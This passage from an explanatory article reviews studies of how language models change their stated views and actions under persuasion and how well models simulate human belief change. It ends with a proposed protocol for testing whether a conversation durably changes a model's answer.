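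| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, action | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated view | Claude 4 Sonnet, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

After debates, Claude changed its actions more often than its stated views. Stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

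These figures count changes between two answers, so they include changes that would have happened anyway. The last row gives a rough idea of how many. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its stated political views after web research, so chance can't explain much of the 13.5 per cent it changed after reading. But it changed 9.9 per cent of its actions after research and 10.1 per cent after reading, and both figures could be mostly noise. The large shifts after debate and persuasion are harder to attribute to chance, though they came from different questions and need their own baseline.

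The models may also have been responding more to the general slant of what they read than to its arguments. Geng and colleagues blacked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political question. Grok 4's answers still shifted 90 per cent of the time after conservative texts, as often as with the full texts. After progressive texts, the rate fell from 70 to 53 per cent. If a person changed her mind about abortion after reading a book with every passage on abortion removed, it would be hard to say that the book's arguments about abortion had persuaded her.

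Geng and colleagues measured all these shifts immediately and left their duration to later research. A model that acts on a claim only while the claim is in its context is closer to accepting it as a premise for the occasion than to believing it.

### Models as stand-ins for people

A researcher who uses models in place of voters needs the models' answers to match those that people would give, whether or not the models "really" change their views. Predictions about lasting persuasion require a match in the average shift, the variation between people, who resists, and how the change fades.

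Simulations often get the average shift in belief wrong. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, gave the same messages about climate change to about 1,100 Americans, to models playing those people, and to models playing invented people. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the simulated participants ended 7.5 points above the real ones on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change, and the invented ones 11.1 points above. The real participants' beliefs barely changed. The team had used 15,000 simulated conversations to choose which persuasive strategies to test on people, and none of the chosen strategies clearly changed beliefs more than the others.

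Models also conform more than people do. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used 12 models to imitate 341 people who had rated a political statement, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The models changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 moved more consistently towards the group.

The best result comes from *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), in which 391 people in the United Kingdom read ChangeMyView comments on three topics. Six models received the same comments, along with each person's characteristics and real starting opinion. Five of the six showed no significant bias in the average final opinion. When the models also had to guess the starting opinions, all six failed.

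Even with the right starting point, the models got the average right but the pattern of change wrong. People mostly kept their opinion and occasionally changed it a lot, while the models made many small changes and gave too many neutral answers. That difference matters for predicting votes. The models' rankings of which comments were convincing were also unrelated to people's rankings. Because most people did not change their opinion, a program that repeated each person's first answer would be hard to beat, but any simulation ought to beat it.

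*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* points to the same weakness in predicting individuals. Eight models judged whether a reply had earned a delta from the poster. Their agreement with the posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and even perfect agreement would only mean that they could predict concessions. Posters tended to reward replies that brought in new material, whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. All eight models became harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, so a researcher can change the result by rewording the instructions.

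In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people with more extreme attitudes changed less, as one would expect of people who are sure of their opinions, but their simulated counterparts changed more. Researchers who used such a simulation to plan a campaign might target the people least likely to change their minds.

PersuasionTrace, the system with a network of linked claims, was meant to fix such faults, but its developers compared it with people only over the course of a conversation.

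### Why a good immediate match would not be enough

A simulation that perfectly reproduced immediate human ratings could still be wrong about which persuader has the larger lasting effect. In the 2025 British study, GPT-4o's conversations were clearly more persuasive than its written message at first, but the difference had almost disappeared a month later. A simulation that matched only the immediate ratings would badly mislead someone planning for an election a month away.

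The content of the persuasion may also affect how much its effect fades. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that favoured either following moral rules or weighing consequences. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had shrunk significantly but not disappeared, while the shift towards weighing consequences had not shrunk significantly. With only about 60 people in each group, this difference may be due to chance, but researchers could not have compared the durability of the two shifts from the first day's ratings alone.

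When researchers simulate the month between the conversation and the follow-up, they largely choose the retention ratio themselves. If they leave the conversation in context and tell the model that a month has passed, it can still read every argument. If they delete the conversation, the model retains nothing from it. If they replace the conversation with a summary, how much the model retains depends on how they wrote the summary.

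Running the simulation longer doesn't solve this. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that models playing people with pronounced traits expressed those traits less as a conversation went on, with scores falling 3.5 points on a 36-point scale between the 6th and 18th turns. A model playing an opponent of rent control might likewise express less opposition over time, and researchers could mistake this for slow persuasion.

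Researchers would need follow-up data from people to validate a simulation of lasting change. They could tune the simulation on some experiments, use it to predict the one-month effects in others, and publish the predictions before surveying anyone. The simulation should predict those effects better than a simple rule, such as assuming that 40 per cent of every effect remains.

### A protocol for testing a model

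Suppose a developer wants to know whether a conversation can change a model's answer to a factual question, whether rent control reduces building. The following steps would separate a change from its imitations:

1. **Repeat the baseline.** Ask the question in 200 new conversations instead of once. Say the model answers yes in 30 per cent of them.
2. **Add a neutral control dialogue.** Run 200 persuasive conversations and 200 of the same length about something else, then ask again. If 80 per cent answer yes after persuasion and 45 per cent after the neutral dialogue, the effect is 35 points, with a margin of error of about 9. Comparing 80 with the baseline would have given 50. The developer should repeat whole conversations, because asking 200 times at the end of a single conversation would measure only that conversation.
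3. **Reword the question.** Ask some copies of the model whether rent control reduces building and others whether it leaves building unaffected. A model that has only become more agreeable will say yes to both. Changing the order of the options also helps to detect a model that is copying a letter or phrase.
4. **Open a fresh context.** Without stored memory, the answer should return to about 30 per cent yes. If the chatbot has a memory, run this step with it switched on and off. A difference between the two is the part that the notes carry over. After further training, compare the new weights with the old ones in the same way.
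5. **Set a task that depends on the belief.** Ask the model to forecast how many homes a city will build after adopting rent control, without mentioning the earlier discussion. Do this both at the end of the original conversations and in fresh ones, and compare the persuasive and neutral groups each time.

If the forecasts differ only at the end of the original conversations, the argument affects the model's work while it stays in the context. Users could then protect themselves by starting a new chat before asking for anything important. If the forecasts still differ in fresh conversations, the developer has to find out whether the cause is a stored note or a change in the weights, because deleting a note would help one user but retraining could affect every user.
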